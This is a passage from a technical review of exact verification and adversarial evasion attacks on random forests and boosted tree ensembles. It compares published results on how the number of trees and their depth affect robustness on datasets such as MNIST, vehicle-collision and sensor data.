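lA ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − lB                  test on the "yes" side
lC ≤ p3 ≤ 1 − lD                  test on the "no" side
−2 lA + lB − lC + 2 lD ≥ 0        the score no longer favours minus

p1, p2, p3 are 0 or 1; each l lies between 0 and 1
```

The solution is p1 = 0, p2 = 1, p3 = 0 and lD = 1, with b = 0.05. This is the same move into leaf D as before. The leaf variables don't need an explicit restriction to 0 or 1, because the constraints force them to take one of those values once the test outcomes are fixed.

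Each tree adds its own leaf constraints to the program, and the score constraint sums the leaf values of all the trees. Thresholds on the same feature from different trees form one ordered chain, p ≤ p′ ≤ p″, which keeps the trees consistent with each other. The program therefore grows in proportion to the number of trees, B, and each extra level of depth can double its size.

The solving time can grow much faster than the program. A standard solver first lets the p variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but gives an answer that may be too small. It then solves the problem with one variable fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and repeats this with other variables. It can abandon any branch whose lower bound exceeds the best valid solution so far. If the first lower bounds are much too small, it can abandon few branches early. For a boosted model of 1,000 trees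 that separates the digits 2 and 6, Chen and colleagues found that the fractional version gave an average change of 0.016, compared with a true minimum of 0.057.

### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues restate the problem as a search in a graph. Each leaf whose box meets the cube around the input is a node, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all joined to each other. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the same graph and explains that a largest clique contains exactly one leaf from each tree and corresponds to one possible output of the ensemble. The input is unstable if the sum of the leaf scores in any of these largest cliques gives the wrong class.

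Checking pairs of leaves is enough to tell whether a whole set of leaves has a point in common, because each leaf is a box that spans an interval along each feature. If all pairs of intervals along a feature overlap, the largest left end lies below the smallest right end, so all the intervals share a stretch. Other shapes can lack this property. For example, three discs can overlap in pairs without having a point in common.

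For B trees with at most L leaves each, and n features, the time for an exact answer is at most of the order of

min{ L^B, (2BL)^n }.

The first term equals 2^(dB) when L = 2^d. The second is polynomial in the size of the ensemble if the number of features is fixed. With 100 trees of depth 3 and two features, the second term is 1,600², or about 2.6 million, whereas the first is about 10^90. With ten features the second term is about 10^32, and for images it is useless. Adding one level of depth increases the second term as much as doubling the number of trees, since either change doubles BL.

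### Trees of depth one

Andriushchenko and Hein showed that the exact robustness of an ensemble of depth-one trees takes only polynomial time to compute, even with many features. Each tree tests a single feature, so the total score splits into a separate sum for each feature. Under the l-infinity norm, each feature may move by up to epsilon regardless of how far the others move. The attacker can therefore choose the worst value for each feature separately, and adding the results gives the worst total score.

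Take three such trees and the input (0.45, 0.40):

| Test | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|
| x1 < 0.5 | −2 | +1 |
| x2 < 0.6 | −1 | +2 |
| x2 < 0.3 | +1 | −1 |

The input's score is −2 − 1 − 1 = −4. The nearest threshold is 0.05 away, and crossing it raises the score to −1. The next is 0.10 away, and moving x2 below 0.3 as well raises the score to +1. This changes its sign, so the minimal perturbation is 0.10. The general method sorts the thresholds by distance and updates each feature's worst score as epsilon grows. Sorting B thresholds takes O(B log B) time and accounts for most of the running time, so the method can handle thousands of trees.

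The method for finding the smallest harmful change depends on both the norm used to measure the change and the depth of the trees. Under L1 or L2, the features share one perturbation budget, so changing one feature more leaves less for the others. At depth 2, the best value of one feature can depend on the value of another, so the sum of the trees' outputs no longer splits into a separate term for each feature.

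### How the cost grows in practice

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani timed VoTE on 3,000 test inputs from the collision data, with perturbations of size 0.05 around each. The table gives the total time in seconds.

| Maximum depth | Forest, 20 trees | Forest, 25 trees | Boosted, 20 trees | Boosted, 25 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 56 | 286 | 26 | 69 |
| 15 | 273 | 1,651 | 222 | 511 |
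| 20 | 367 | 2,520 | – | – |

Adding five trees made the forests five to seven times slower to verify. Raising the maximum depth from 10 to 15 had a similar effect, but raising it from 15 to 20 added only about a third to a half to the time, probably because many branches end before they reach the limit. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added 25 noisy copies of every training example, the trees had more examples to separate and grew fuller. Verifying the forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20 then took 53,387 seconds (almost 15 hours), 21 times as long as without the noisy copies.

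The boosted models were quicker to verify at equal size, perhaps partly because they were built with CatBoost. By default, this library uses the same test for all nodes at the same level of a tree, so a tree of depth 10 has 10 distinct tests instead of up to 1,023.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, applied the 2016 integer program to forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. Verification time grew steeply with both the number of trees and their depth, either exponentially or like a high power. Using a tenth of the trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster, whereas it would have been only 10 times faster if time were proportional to the number of trees. Tuned boosted models were about ten times faster to verify than tuned forests, but the tuning had chosen different numbers of trees and depths for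 the two.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

When finding the exact minimal perturbation takes too long, researchers can bound its size instead. The size of any harmful change found by an attack is an upper bound, and a certificate, which proves that no change up to some size is harmful, gives a lower bound.

The simplest certificate adds up the scores of the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree, even if the leaves' boxes don't overlap. No allowed change to the input can produce a worse score than this total, so the input is stable if the total still favours the right class. However, the total can be far too pessimistic. For the earlier pair of depth-one trees with opposite scores of −3 and +1, the actual sum is −2 everywhere, but the certificate adds the two +1 scores and gets +2.

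Chen and colleagues improve the bound by merging small groups of trees, usually two to four, and keeping only the combinations that can occur together. They can then merge the groups in the same way. Each round takes more time and never loosens the bound, and merging all the trees gives the exact answer. The table compares the average certificate, exact value and attack result for some of their ordinary boosted models, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1.

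| Dataset | Trees, depth | Certificate | Exact | Attack | Time, certificate | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, 6 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| Diabetes | 20, 5 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.018 s | 0.061 s |
| Web spam | 100, 8 | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.4 s | 47 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000, 4 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 0.6 s | 23 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300, 8 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 1.3 s | 68 min |

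The times are averages per input. The 1,000 shallow trees took much less time to solve than the 300 deeper ones, which can have almost five times as many leaves in total. The certificates stayed within about a third of the exact values. The attack's estimates were 5% too high on the smallest model and about 35 times too high on web spam. The models differ in their data as well as their size, so these figures don't show how fast an attack's error grows with B or d.

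The attack in the table uses only the predicted class. It chooses a direction, finds the distance to the decision boundary in that direction by repeated halving, and then adjusts the direction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used it again in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, on 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. For an ordinary boosted model of 1,000 trees, the attack needed an average change of 0.168, while the exact minimum was 0.064. For a model of 1,000 trees trained to resist attacks, it needed 0.406, and the exact minimum was 0.315.

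The attack's error distorts the comparison between the two models, because it overstated the ordinary model's resistance by a factor of 2.6 and the robustly trained model's by only 1.3. Based on the attack's results, robust training made the smallest harmful change 2.4 times as large, but the exact values give a factor of 4.9. A comparison between a small and a large ensemble can go wrong in the same way if the attack is worse at finding the weaknesses of one of them.

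### Better attacks and faster searches

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) closed much of this gap with an attack that uses the structure of the trees. The attack starts from a misclassified input and records which leaf it reaches in each tree. It then searches for combinations of leaves that differ in one tree, are still misclassified and lie closer to the original input. It needs to check only the trees whose boxes stop the misclassified input from moving closer to the original. It moves to the best combination it finds and repeats until there is no improvement. It does this from 20 random starting points and keeps the closest result.

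They tested it on an ordinary boosted model for all ten MNIST digits, with 200 trees per class and a depth of 8:

| Method | Average change | Multiple of the exact value | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT (sees only the class) | 0.195 | 13.9 | 3.7 s |
| Cube (random changes to a few features) | 0.056 | 4.0 | 4.4 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.24 s |
| Integer program | 0.014 | 1 | 375 s |

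Someone who relied on Sign-OPT would conclude that fooling this model takes a change of about 20% of the brightness range, when 1.4% is enough on average. On HIGGS, the new attack took 0.036 seconds per input and the integer program took 52 minutes, with almost the same result. For random forests, the new attack's average change was at most 1.17 times the exact value on all nine datasets. The same attack can be nearly exact for forests and off by a factor of two for boosted trees, so this difference matters when comparing the two.

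*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster search for testing many inputs on one model. It relies on the finding that harmful changes tend to use the same few features. In 10,000 attacks on each of two datasets, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks. The method identifies the features that change often from the first attacks. For later inputs, it holds the other features constant and removes every branch that this makes unreachable.

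Any harmful change in the reduced ensemble also works on the full one, because the changed input follows the same branches. If a search of the reduced ensemble finds nothing, a harmful change may still exist, so one version of the method searches the full ensemble next. Average speedups ranged from 4 to 9 times, and the largest was 36 times.

Cascioli and colleagues applied this both to the integer program and to Veritas, a heuristic search through the graph of leaves, which they describe as the fastest approximate attack they know of. They also say the 2016 program is still the most frequently used exact formulation. Such speedups make larger ensembles practical to search, but the computation required still grows steeply with size.

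### Hard to attack is not the same as robust

A search can fail more often on a larger ensemble even if that ensemble is no more robust to small changes. Suppose an attack draws points at random from the cube of allowed changes, and the only misclassified region in it spans 1% of the cube's width in each of three features. That region fills a millionth of the cube, so the attack needs about a million tries to hit it. Deeper trees can create smaller regions, so random search may fail more often even if the nearest error is no further away.

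Exact solvers can also mislead, because a model that is harder to solve may be less robust. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model of 1,000 trees on examples in which an attacker had changed up to 28 pixels. The solver was still running on this model after a day, so they started it from the result of a fast attack and took the best solution it found in an hour. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, even these unfinished searches found much smaller harmful changes than the exact minimum for the ordinary model. An unfinished search can only overstate the minimal perturbation, so the model that was harder to solve was clearly less robust under those three norms. Under L0, it appeared to be the most robust of all the models tested, but those searches were also unfinished, so the true minimum could be lower.

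How timeouts are counted can also create a false effect of size. Suppose a method tests 100 correctly classified inputs, proves 60 stable, finds harmful changes for 25 and runs out of time on the other 15. The number of stable inputs is between 60 and 75. Larger ensembles tend to cause more timeouts, so counting timeouts as stable makes these ensembles look more robust, while counting them as unstable makes them look less robust. Leaving timeouts out restricts the comparison to inputs that were easy to solve.

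An attack that gets weaker as ensembles grow makes the larger ensemble look more robust by comparison than it is. A certificate that gets looser has the opposite effect. Using both can show which ensemble is more robust without finding the exact smallest harmful change for either. If the certified distance for the larger ensemble exceeds the size of a harmful change that an attack found for the smaller one, the larger ensemble is more robust on that input, however loose the two bounds are.

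## Exact verification of ensembles of different sizes

With exact verification, a comparison between small and large ensembles does not depend on the quality of the attack. Three research teams have used it on ensembles of several sizes trained in the ordinary way. Their results mostly agree on the effect of the number of trees but not on the effect of depth. Deeper trees made forests much less robust on some datasets but more robust on handwritten digits.

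### Vehicle collisions

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that deeper trees were much less robust on the simulated collision data they also used to time their tool, VoTE. The model predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, using six features that include the distance between them and the speed of one vehicle. The training set had 30,000 cases. VoTE checked 3,000 test cases against every perturbation of size 0.05, which is 5% of the range of most features.

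They also retrained each model after adding the 25 noisy copies of every training case. Each copy had the original label and a random shift of up to 0.05 in every feature. The last two columns show robustness after this retraining.

| Model | Depth | Accuracy, 20 trees | Robustness, 20 trees | Robustness, 25 trees | With noisy copies, 20 trees | With noisy copies, 25 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
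| Forest | 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% |
| Forest | 15 | 93.0% | 34.1% | 35.1% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Forest | 20 | 94.2% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| Boosted | 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| Boosted | 10 | 95.5% | 34.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 34.2% |
| Boosted | 15 | 95.8% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 33.3% | 32.5% |

When depth increased from 10 to 20, the forest of 20 trees gained 3.8 points of accuracy but lost 19.4 points of robustness, and its fragility rose from 41.5% to 64.7%. When depth increased from 5 to 10, the boosted models lost about ten points of robustness with 20 trees and about six with 25. Increasing their depth further to 15 barely reduced robustness. At a similar accuracy of about 93%, boosted models with trees of depth 5 were about ten points more robust than forests with trees of depth 15.

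Adding five trees raised the forests' robustness by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points and lowered the boosted models' robustness by 0.2 to 4.1 points. With 3,000 test cases, a share near 40% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so only the drop from 44.5% to 40.4% is clearly larger than sampling error. The comparison also covers a very narrow range of sizes. Going from 20 to 25 trees lowers the earlier bound on the standard deviation of a forest's vote, 0.5/√B, only from about 11 to 10 percentage points, so even a real benefit from averaging would be hard to detect.

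Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added the noisy copies because they suspected that the models had overfitted to noiseless examples. The copies helped the shallow models most. For forests of 20 trees, robustness rose by 10.5 points at depth 10 but by only 1.8 points at depth 20, which widened the gap between the shallowest and deepest forests from 19 to 28 points. Robustness fell slightly for the boosted models of depth 15.

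Random noise may be too sparse to protect deep trees. Each of the six features can move up or down, which divides the cube around a training case into 64 parts, and 25 random copies land in only about 21 of them on average. A deep tree can still have a leaf with the wrong label in a part that contains no copies. Noise can also move copies of cases near the true boundary across it while they keep their old labels, and deep trees reproduce those wrong labels. Both explanations are inferences from how trees fit data.

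### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, the same tool gave the opposite result for depth. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani let the attacker change pixels by up to one brightness step out of 255 within a single 5-by-5-pixel window anywhere in the image. They counted an image as robust if the model classified it correctly under every allowed change in every window.

| Model | Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Robustness |
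|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 20 | 93.8% | 75.2% |
| Forest | 10 | 25 | 94.2% | 74.8% |
| Forest | 15 | 20 | 95.8% | 82.8% |
| Forest | 15 | 25 | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Forest | 20 | 20 | 96.0% | 82.3% |
| Forest | 20 | 25 | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| Boosted | 5 | 75 | 94.5% | 60.9% |
| Boosted | 5 | 150 | 95.3% | 67.3% |
| Boosted | 5 | 300 | 95.7% | 68.6% |
| Boosted | 10 | 25 | 94.9% | 65.8% |
| Boosted | 10 | 50 | 95.7% | 73.9% |
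| Boosted | 10 | 100 | 96.3% | 78.8% |

The forests gained eight or nine points between depths 10 and 15 but did not improve further at depth 20. The boosted models improved with both more depth and more trees, although going from 150 to 300 trees at depth 5 added only 1.3 points. Adding depth improved robustness more than adding trees, since 50 boosted trees of depth 10 were more robust than 300 of depth 5.

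Ranzato and Zanella removed the window and let all 784 pixels change by one step at once. They trained forests with Gini impurity and with entropy, two splitting rules that score how well a test separates the classes. Entropy made the larger forests clearly more stable. The table gives the entropy results from their tool, Silva. The ranges cover images that Silva did not resolve within one second.

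| Trees | Depth limit | Accuracy | Stability | Robustness | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 76.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 25 | 91.3% | 28.4% | 27.9% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 91.3% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 68.9% |
| 25 | 5 | 85.6% | 19.7% | 19.2% | 66.4% |
| 25 | 25 | 96.2% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 56.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 96.2% | 36.4% | 36.2% | 60.0% |
| 50 | 5 | 85.4% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 61.7% |
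| 50 | 25 | 96.5% | 41.6–44.6% | 41.5–44.5% | 52.0–55.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 96.6% | 39.9–42.7% | 39.8–42.6% | 54.0–56.8% |

At a depth limit of 25, more trees made the forest more robust and less fragile. Better accuracy explains only part of this, since between 25 and 50 trees accuracy rose by 0.3 points and robustness by between 2.2 and 5.2 points. The Gini forests followed the same pattern, with stability rising from 21.4% to 31.8% and then to about 35%. When Ranzato and Zanella compared forests of 5 to 75 trees, the one with 75 trees and a depth limit of 25 was the most stable. At depth 5, the effect of extra trees was less clear. Going from 5 to 25 trees raised accuracy by almost ten points but hardly changed robustness.

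Ranzato and Zanella attribute the lower stability at a depth limit of 50 to overfitting. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy was almost identical at limits of 25 and 50, which suggests that few branches go beyond 25 tests and that the forests hardly differ. With 50 trees, the stability ranges for the two limits overlap, and Gini forests of that size had stabilities of 35.2% and 35.3%.

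Chance in training could account for some of the drop. Ranzato and Zanella compared their results with VoTE's for separately trained forests of the same sizes, and the robustness of one pair differed by 3.6 points, which they could not explain. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, ran both tools on identical models. Whenever the tools resolved the same number of images, they verified the same number as robust. The earlier gap probably came from the models and data rather than the tools, so a three-point difference between two forests is little evidence of an effect of size.

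The boosted models were far more robust to the same perturbation:

| Boosted trees | Depth | Accuracy | Robustness | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 95.6% | 94.0% | 1.6% |
| 75 | 5 | 94.8% | 91.3% | 3.5% |
| 75 | 10 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 3.2% |
| 150 | 10 | 96.7% | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 4.5 ± 0.4% |

Tripling the number of trees at depth 10 reduced robustness by only 1.8 points but almost tripled fragility. In VoTE's results for separately trained models, robustness fell less, from 92.4% with 50 trees to 91.9% with 100. At 75 trees, the deeper model was more robust, as in the window experiment.

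The two experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of adding boosted trees, and their robustness levels also differ in an unexpected direction. With 50 trees of depth 10, robustness was 73.9% against changes in one small window but 94.0% against changes to the whole image, even though the latter is the stronger attack. Both pairs of researchers used CatBoost, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani set the learning rate to 0.5 for the window experiment, while Ranzato and Zanella kept the default. A high rate lets each tree change the total more, so crossing one threshold can do more damage. This could explain the gap, but neither pair varied the rate.

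### Thresholds next to black

An invisible change of one brightness step makes a forest of 50 deep trees fail on more than half of all images. This may be because many thresholds lie right next to the value of a black pixel.

MNIST brightness values are whole numbers, and most pixels are black, with a value of 0. A tree may split the images at a node by whether a certain pixel has any ink, placing the threshold halfway between 0 and the faintest ink value among the training images at that node. Even if most of the inked values are around 200, a single image with a value of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, so brightening a black pixel by one step crosses it. If the faintest value were 40, the threshold would be 20, and crossing it would take about 20 steps.

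A rough calculation shows that some such clustering is likely. If thresholds were spread evenly over the brightness range, one step up from black would have about a 1/255 chance of crossing a given threshold. A path with 25 tests would then have at most about a 10% chance of containing a reachable threshold, so the attacker could change the paths taken in about five of 50 trees. For grey pixels, which can also get darker, the number doubles to about ten. Only images on which the right digit had a fairly narrow lead would then be fragile, but Silva found that at least 52% were.

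The window experiment suggests that the reachable thresholds are spread over much of the image. For forests of 25 trees and depth 10, fragility was about 19% when the attacker could change one window and about 70% when every pixel could be changed. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also show an image that such a forest misclassifies after one pixel changes by one step.

The evidence from the boosted models is mixed. A forest and a boosted model, each with 50 trees of depth 10, both apply at most 500 tests to an input, but fragility was 64% for the forest and 1.6% for the boosted model. The number of tests therefore can't explain the difference. The position of the thresholds could, or the boosted model might be less fragile because it scores the right digit further ahead of the others. Using CatBoost is not enough to make a model robust, because the boosted model with a learning rate of 0.5 had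 a fragility of about 22% in the window experiment.

The explanation fits these results, but it remains an inference because neither pair of researchers reports where the thresholds lie. It would be easy to check. If it is right, robustness should be much higher at a perturbation size of 0.4 than at 1, because a change of less than half a step can't take a black pixel across a threshold at 0.5. Going from 1 to 2 should make much less difference. Another check would be to move each threshold at 0.5 to the middle of the gap between black and typical ink, then verify the forest again.

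### Sensor readings

Forests can also be very fragile on data without many values equal to zero. Ranzato and Zanella used Silva on Sensorless, a dataset of 48 measurements of electric drive signals with 11 possible classes. They scaled the features to run from 0 to 1 and allowed perturbations of size 0.01. From left to right, the table gives robustness on 10,000 test inputs for forests of 20, 25, 30 and 35 trees and boosted models of 15, 20, 25 and 30 trees.

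| Model | Depth | Accuracy | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 5 | about 90% | 27.7% | 31.0% | 33.1% | 34.4% |
| Forest | 10 | 99.6–99.7% | 22.9% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| Forest | 15 | 99.9% | 20.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Forest | 20 | 99.8–99.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 21.4% |
| Boosted | 5 | 97.0–98.4% | 18.9% | 15.3% | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Boosted | 6 | 98.0–98.9% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 22.6% | 20.1% |
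| Boosted | 7 | 98.1–99.1% | 17.3% | 14.4% | 14.7% | 13.7% |

Forests gained three to seven points from 15 extra trees at every depth, while boosted models lost four to nine. Accuracy hardly changed in the deeper forests, so almost all of their gain came from lower fragility. Depth had the opposite effect to the one it had on MNIST. Forests of depth 5 were the most robust but made errors on a tenth of the inputs, while deeper ones made almost none. The boosted models were highly robust on MNIST but not on this dataset.

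The boosted models' odd peak at depth 6 appears at all four tree counts, but these results are probably not independent. With the same settings, the first 15 trees of a 30-tree boosted model are normally identical to the 15-tree model, so an unusually good start carries over to the larger models. Repeated training on different data samples would show whether the peak at depth 6 recurs.

### The perturbation that defeats a tenth of the inputs

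Gerlach and colleagues measured robustness differently. Instead of fixing a perturbation size and counting the inputs that withstand it, they searched for the size at which an attack succeeds on about 10% of the inputs that the model would otherwise get right. In symbols, they looked for the epsilon that gives

1 − (accuracy under attack) / (ordinary accuracy) = 0.1.

The forests had 5, 11, 25, 56 or 125 trees and depth limits of 3, 4, 5, 7 or 9. For each combination, epsilon was adjusted until the exact success rate was within two percentage points of 10%, and median results were plotted for four datasets. A smaller epsilon means a more susceptible model.

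The harmful perturbation shrank as the trees got deeper on three of the four datasets: Adult (census records), German Credit and a set of payment transactions for fraud detection. The fourth, Ionosphere, showed no clear relationship. It has only 351 examples, and the paper suggests that small trees already learn enough from them, so further splits add little. A tree also stops growing when its leaves are pure, so a depth limit of 9 may produce nearly the same trees as a limit of 7.

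The number of trees had little or no effect once there were enough of them. Gerlach and colleagues call its influence unclear and don't say how many trees are enough. They describe both trends from plotted curves, without estimating how large the trends are. Still, they tested forests of 5 to 125 trees, a much wider range than in the other experiments on forests, and the result fits the theoretical argument that a forest approaches a limit as trees are added.

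Their measure covers only the most easily fooled tenth of the inputs. Silva's results on digits depend on inputs nearer the middle of the robustness range, because the one-step perturbation used there fools the model on more than half of the inputs. Extra trees could therefore help typical inputs while doing little for the most easily fooled tenth.

### Exact studies that measure something else

Other recent exact work has used ensembles of many sizes without measuring how size affects robustness. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies glitches, which are places where the output swings one way and back again as a single feature rises slightly. In a breast cancer model, raising a measure of dents in the cell outlines from 0.0507 to 0.0526 cut the predicted chance of cancer from 80% to 29%, and raising it further to 0.0539 brought the chance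 back up to 71%. The paper defines the size of a glitch as the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs.

Almost all of the 15 models tested, which had between 4 and 1,000 trees, had glitches. But most of these models were trained on different datasets, and the experiment that varied the number of trees measured only computing time, so it gives no evidence about whether larger ensembles have more or larger glitches.

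A single tree can have a glitch, although Chandra and colleagues claim that a glitch needs thresholds from two different trees. For example, a tree can output +1 when x is at most 0.4, −1 when x is above 0.4 and at most 0.5, and +1 when x is above 0.5. Raising x from 0.39 to 0.45 and then to 0.51 changes the output from +1 to −1 and back. Their proof establishes only that there must be two different thresholds, and these can belong to the same tree. Greater depth can therefore create glitches without any increase in the number of trees.

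Naik and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of size. Their tool, XCount, counts the regions of the input space in which a change to chosen features can shift the output by more than a set amount. They ran it on models with 10 to 100 trees and depths from 3 to 6, but they report how long the counting took and don't report how the count varied with size. XCount finished on fewer than half of the models with more than 400 thresholds, so a trend calculated from the finished cases would exclude many of the largest models.

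In a smaller test on the Adult data, Naik and colleagues varied L1 regularisation, a training penalty that discourages extra splits. They pooled results from models with 20 to 40 trees and depth limits of 3 or 4. Stronger regularisation reduced the number of sensitive regions while barely affecting accuracy. Ensembles with the same number of trees and the same depth limit can thus differ in how many places a small change matters.

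A large ensemble can be very robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026), Zaro used an exact search to verify a forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees with depth 8, both of which detect attacks in network traffic. The attacker could change 42 of 82 features by up to 0.2 on a standardised logarithmic scale, enough to roughly double a typical feature. The search certified that the forest would still detect at least 99.8% of the malicious traffic, and the XGBoost model practically all of it. With changes of up to 0.5, the certified rates were still at least 98.8% for the forest and 99.3% for the XGBoost model. Zaro trained each type of model at only one size, so the study doesn't establish whether a smaller model would have done worse.

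### Why the results differ

The table brings together the results of the experiments that varied size.

| Model | Dataset and perturbation | More trees | Deeper trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Collisions, 0.05 | Little change, 20 to 25 trees | Much less robust |
| Boosted | Collisions, 0.05 | Slightly less robust | Less robust up to depth 10, then flat |
| Forest | Digits, one step in a window | Little change, 20 to 25 trees | More robust up to depth 15, then flat |
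| Boosted | Digits, one step in a window | More robust | More robust |
| Forest | Digits, one step anywhere | More robust at depth 25, less clear at depth 5 | More robust up to 25, then the same or slightly less |
| Boosted | Digits, one step anywhere | Slightly less robust | Slightly more robust |
| Forest | Sensor readings, 0.01 | More robust | Less robust |
| Boosted | Sensor readings, 0.01 | Less robust | Highest at depth 6 |
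| Forest | Adult, German Credit, fraud; size that defeats 10% | Little or no clear effect | Less robust |
| Forest | Ionosphere; size that defeats 10% | Little or no clear effect | No clear effect |

Adding trees never clearly reduced the robustness of forests, but it did reduce the robustness of boosted models in three of four experiments. One would expect this if averaging removes chance differences between trees and boosting keeps changing the model. The effect of depth depends much more on the data. The explanations below are inferences, because no experiment isolates a single cause.

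The number of features and the size of epsilon determine how many thresholds an attacker can reach. On the collision data, a perturbation of 0.05 in each direction covers a tenth of most features' ranges. Twenty forest trees of depth 10 can contain up to 20,460 tests on only six features, which would put about 340 thresholds per feature within reach. The attacker can then use most of the extra tests in deeper trees. On MNIST, the tests are spread over hundreds of pixels and one step covers less than 1% of each pixel's range, so the attacker usually can't reach a new threshold unless it lies next to the pixel's current value.

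Thresholds next to black should be more common near the root of a tree than far below it. A node near the root holds thousands of training images, and one of them probably has very faint ink at the chosen pixel. A deep node holds few images, so the faintest ink is often much brighter and the threshold lies further from 0. If thresholds next to black are the main weakness on MNIST, extra levels would add mostly harmless tests. They could also still lead to the right digit after the attacker has crossed a threshold higher up.

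Underfitting at low depth probably reduces robustness on MNIST too. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves for ten digits, and even 50 such trees reached an accuracy of only 85%. In such a forest the right digit often has a narrow lead, which can be overturned by changing the predictions of a few trees. Deeper trees widen the lead. This isn't always enough to make a forest more robust, however, since on the sensor data going from depth 5 to depth 10 made the forests less robust even though it removed almost all of the errors.

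A shallow tree that misses the real boundary between the classes can be robust wherever its answer happens to be right. Deeper trees may lose some of this robustness by learning the boundary, which makes inputs near it fragile even though the model has improved. Chandra and colleagues provide some evidence that inputs are often this close to a real boundary. For test inputs where a small change altered the prediction, they checked whether training examples of both classes lay within the same distance. This was true of 349 of 352 inputs for an ordinary diabetes model, but only 10 of 125 for a web spam model. Fragility on the diabetes data therefore comes largely from overlapping classes, and changing the number or depth of trees could do little to reduce it.

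Which features the attacker can change also matters. On the collision and sensor data, the attacker could change every feature, whereas Zaro kept 40 of 82 features fixed, including the server's responses. Zaro suggests, but did not check, that many of the trees' tests use those fixed features. Adding trees or levels may create more such tests, but the attacker can't cross their thresholds.

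## Inputs that stay wrong under every small change

Robustness and fragility describe inputs that an ensemble classifies correctly before any attack. The inputs it gets wrong are counted separately, as either breakage or consistent misclassifications, which stay wrong under every allowed change.

Consistent misclassifications are harder to notice than other misclassifications. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can test a prediction by trying slightly different versions of the input, and has reason to doubt it if the answer changes. For a consistent misclassification the answer never changes, so it passes this test just as a robust input does. An exact verifier also reports "stable" in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the true label.

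The counterpart to breakage in research on neural networks is the hypocritical example, which *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) defines as a slightly changed input that a model gets right although it gets the original wrong. A "false friend" could use such changes to hide a model's mistakes. With two classes, every case of breakage allows this, except for ties. With ten digits, the new answer may also be wrong, so breakage is only an upper limit on the errors that a false friend could hide.

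### Digits

Ranzato and Zanella measured both shares for their MNIST forests, with changes of one brightness step in every pixel. The table's last two columns are calculated from their figures, with ranges where rounding or unresolved images prevent an exact value.

| Trees | Depth limit | Test error | Consistent misclassification | Breakage | Stable share of errors | Stable share of correct answers |
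|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 23.9% | 2.2% | 21.7% | 9% | 24% |
| 5 | 25 | 8.7% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 5–6% | 31% |
| 5 | 50 | 8.7% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 4–5% | 25% |
| 25 | 5 | 14.4% | 0.5% | 13.9% | 3–4% | 22% |
| 25 | 25 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 1–4% | 41% |
| 25 | 50 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 1–4% | 38% |
| 50 | 5 | 14.6% | 0.6% | 14.0% | about 4% | 28% |
| 50 | 25 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 1–4% | 43–46% |
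| 50 | 50 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 1–4% | 41–44% |

The smallest forest consistently misclassifies about 220 of the 10,000 test images, and the large, deep ones about 10. At depth 5, the share of such images falls from 2.2% with 5 trees to 0.5% with 25, then rises to 0.6% with 50. That rise is about ten images, too few to distinguish from chance.

Ranzato and Zanella conclude that the share falls as the size of the forest, measured as B × d, increases. They put it at about 0.4% for forests of up to 50 trees with depth 25. This fits their table only loosely, since the eight forests up to that size range from 0.1% to 2.2%, with a median of 0.45%. They add that breakage seems to converge towards 3.5%. Because almost every error of a large forest is breakage, this is nearly the same as saying that accuracy levels off.

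### Fewer errors and less stable errors

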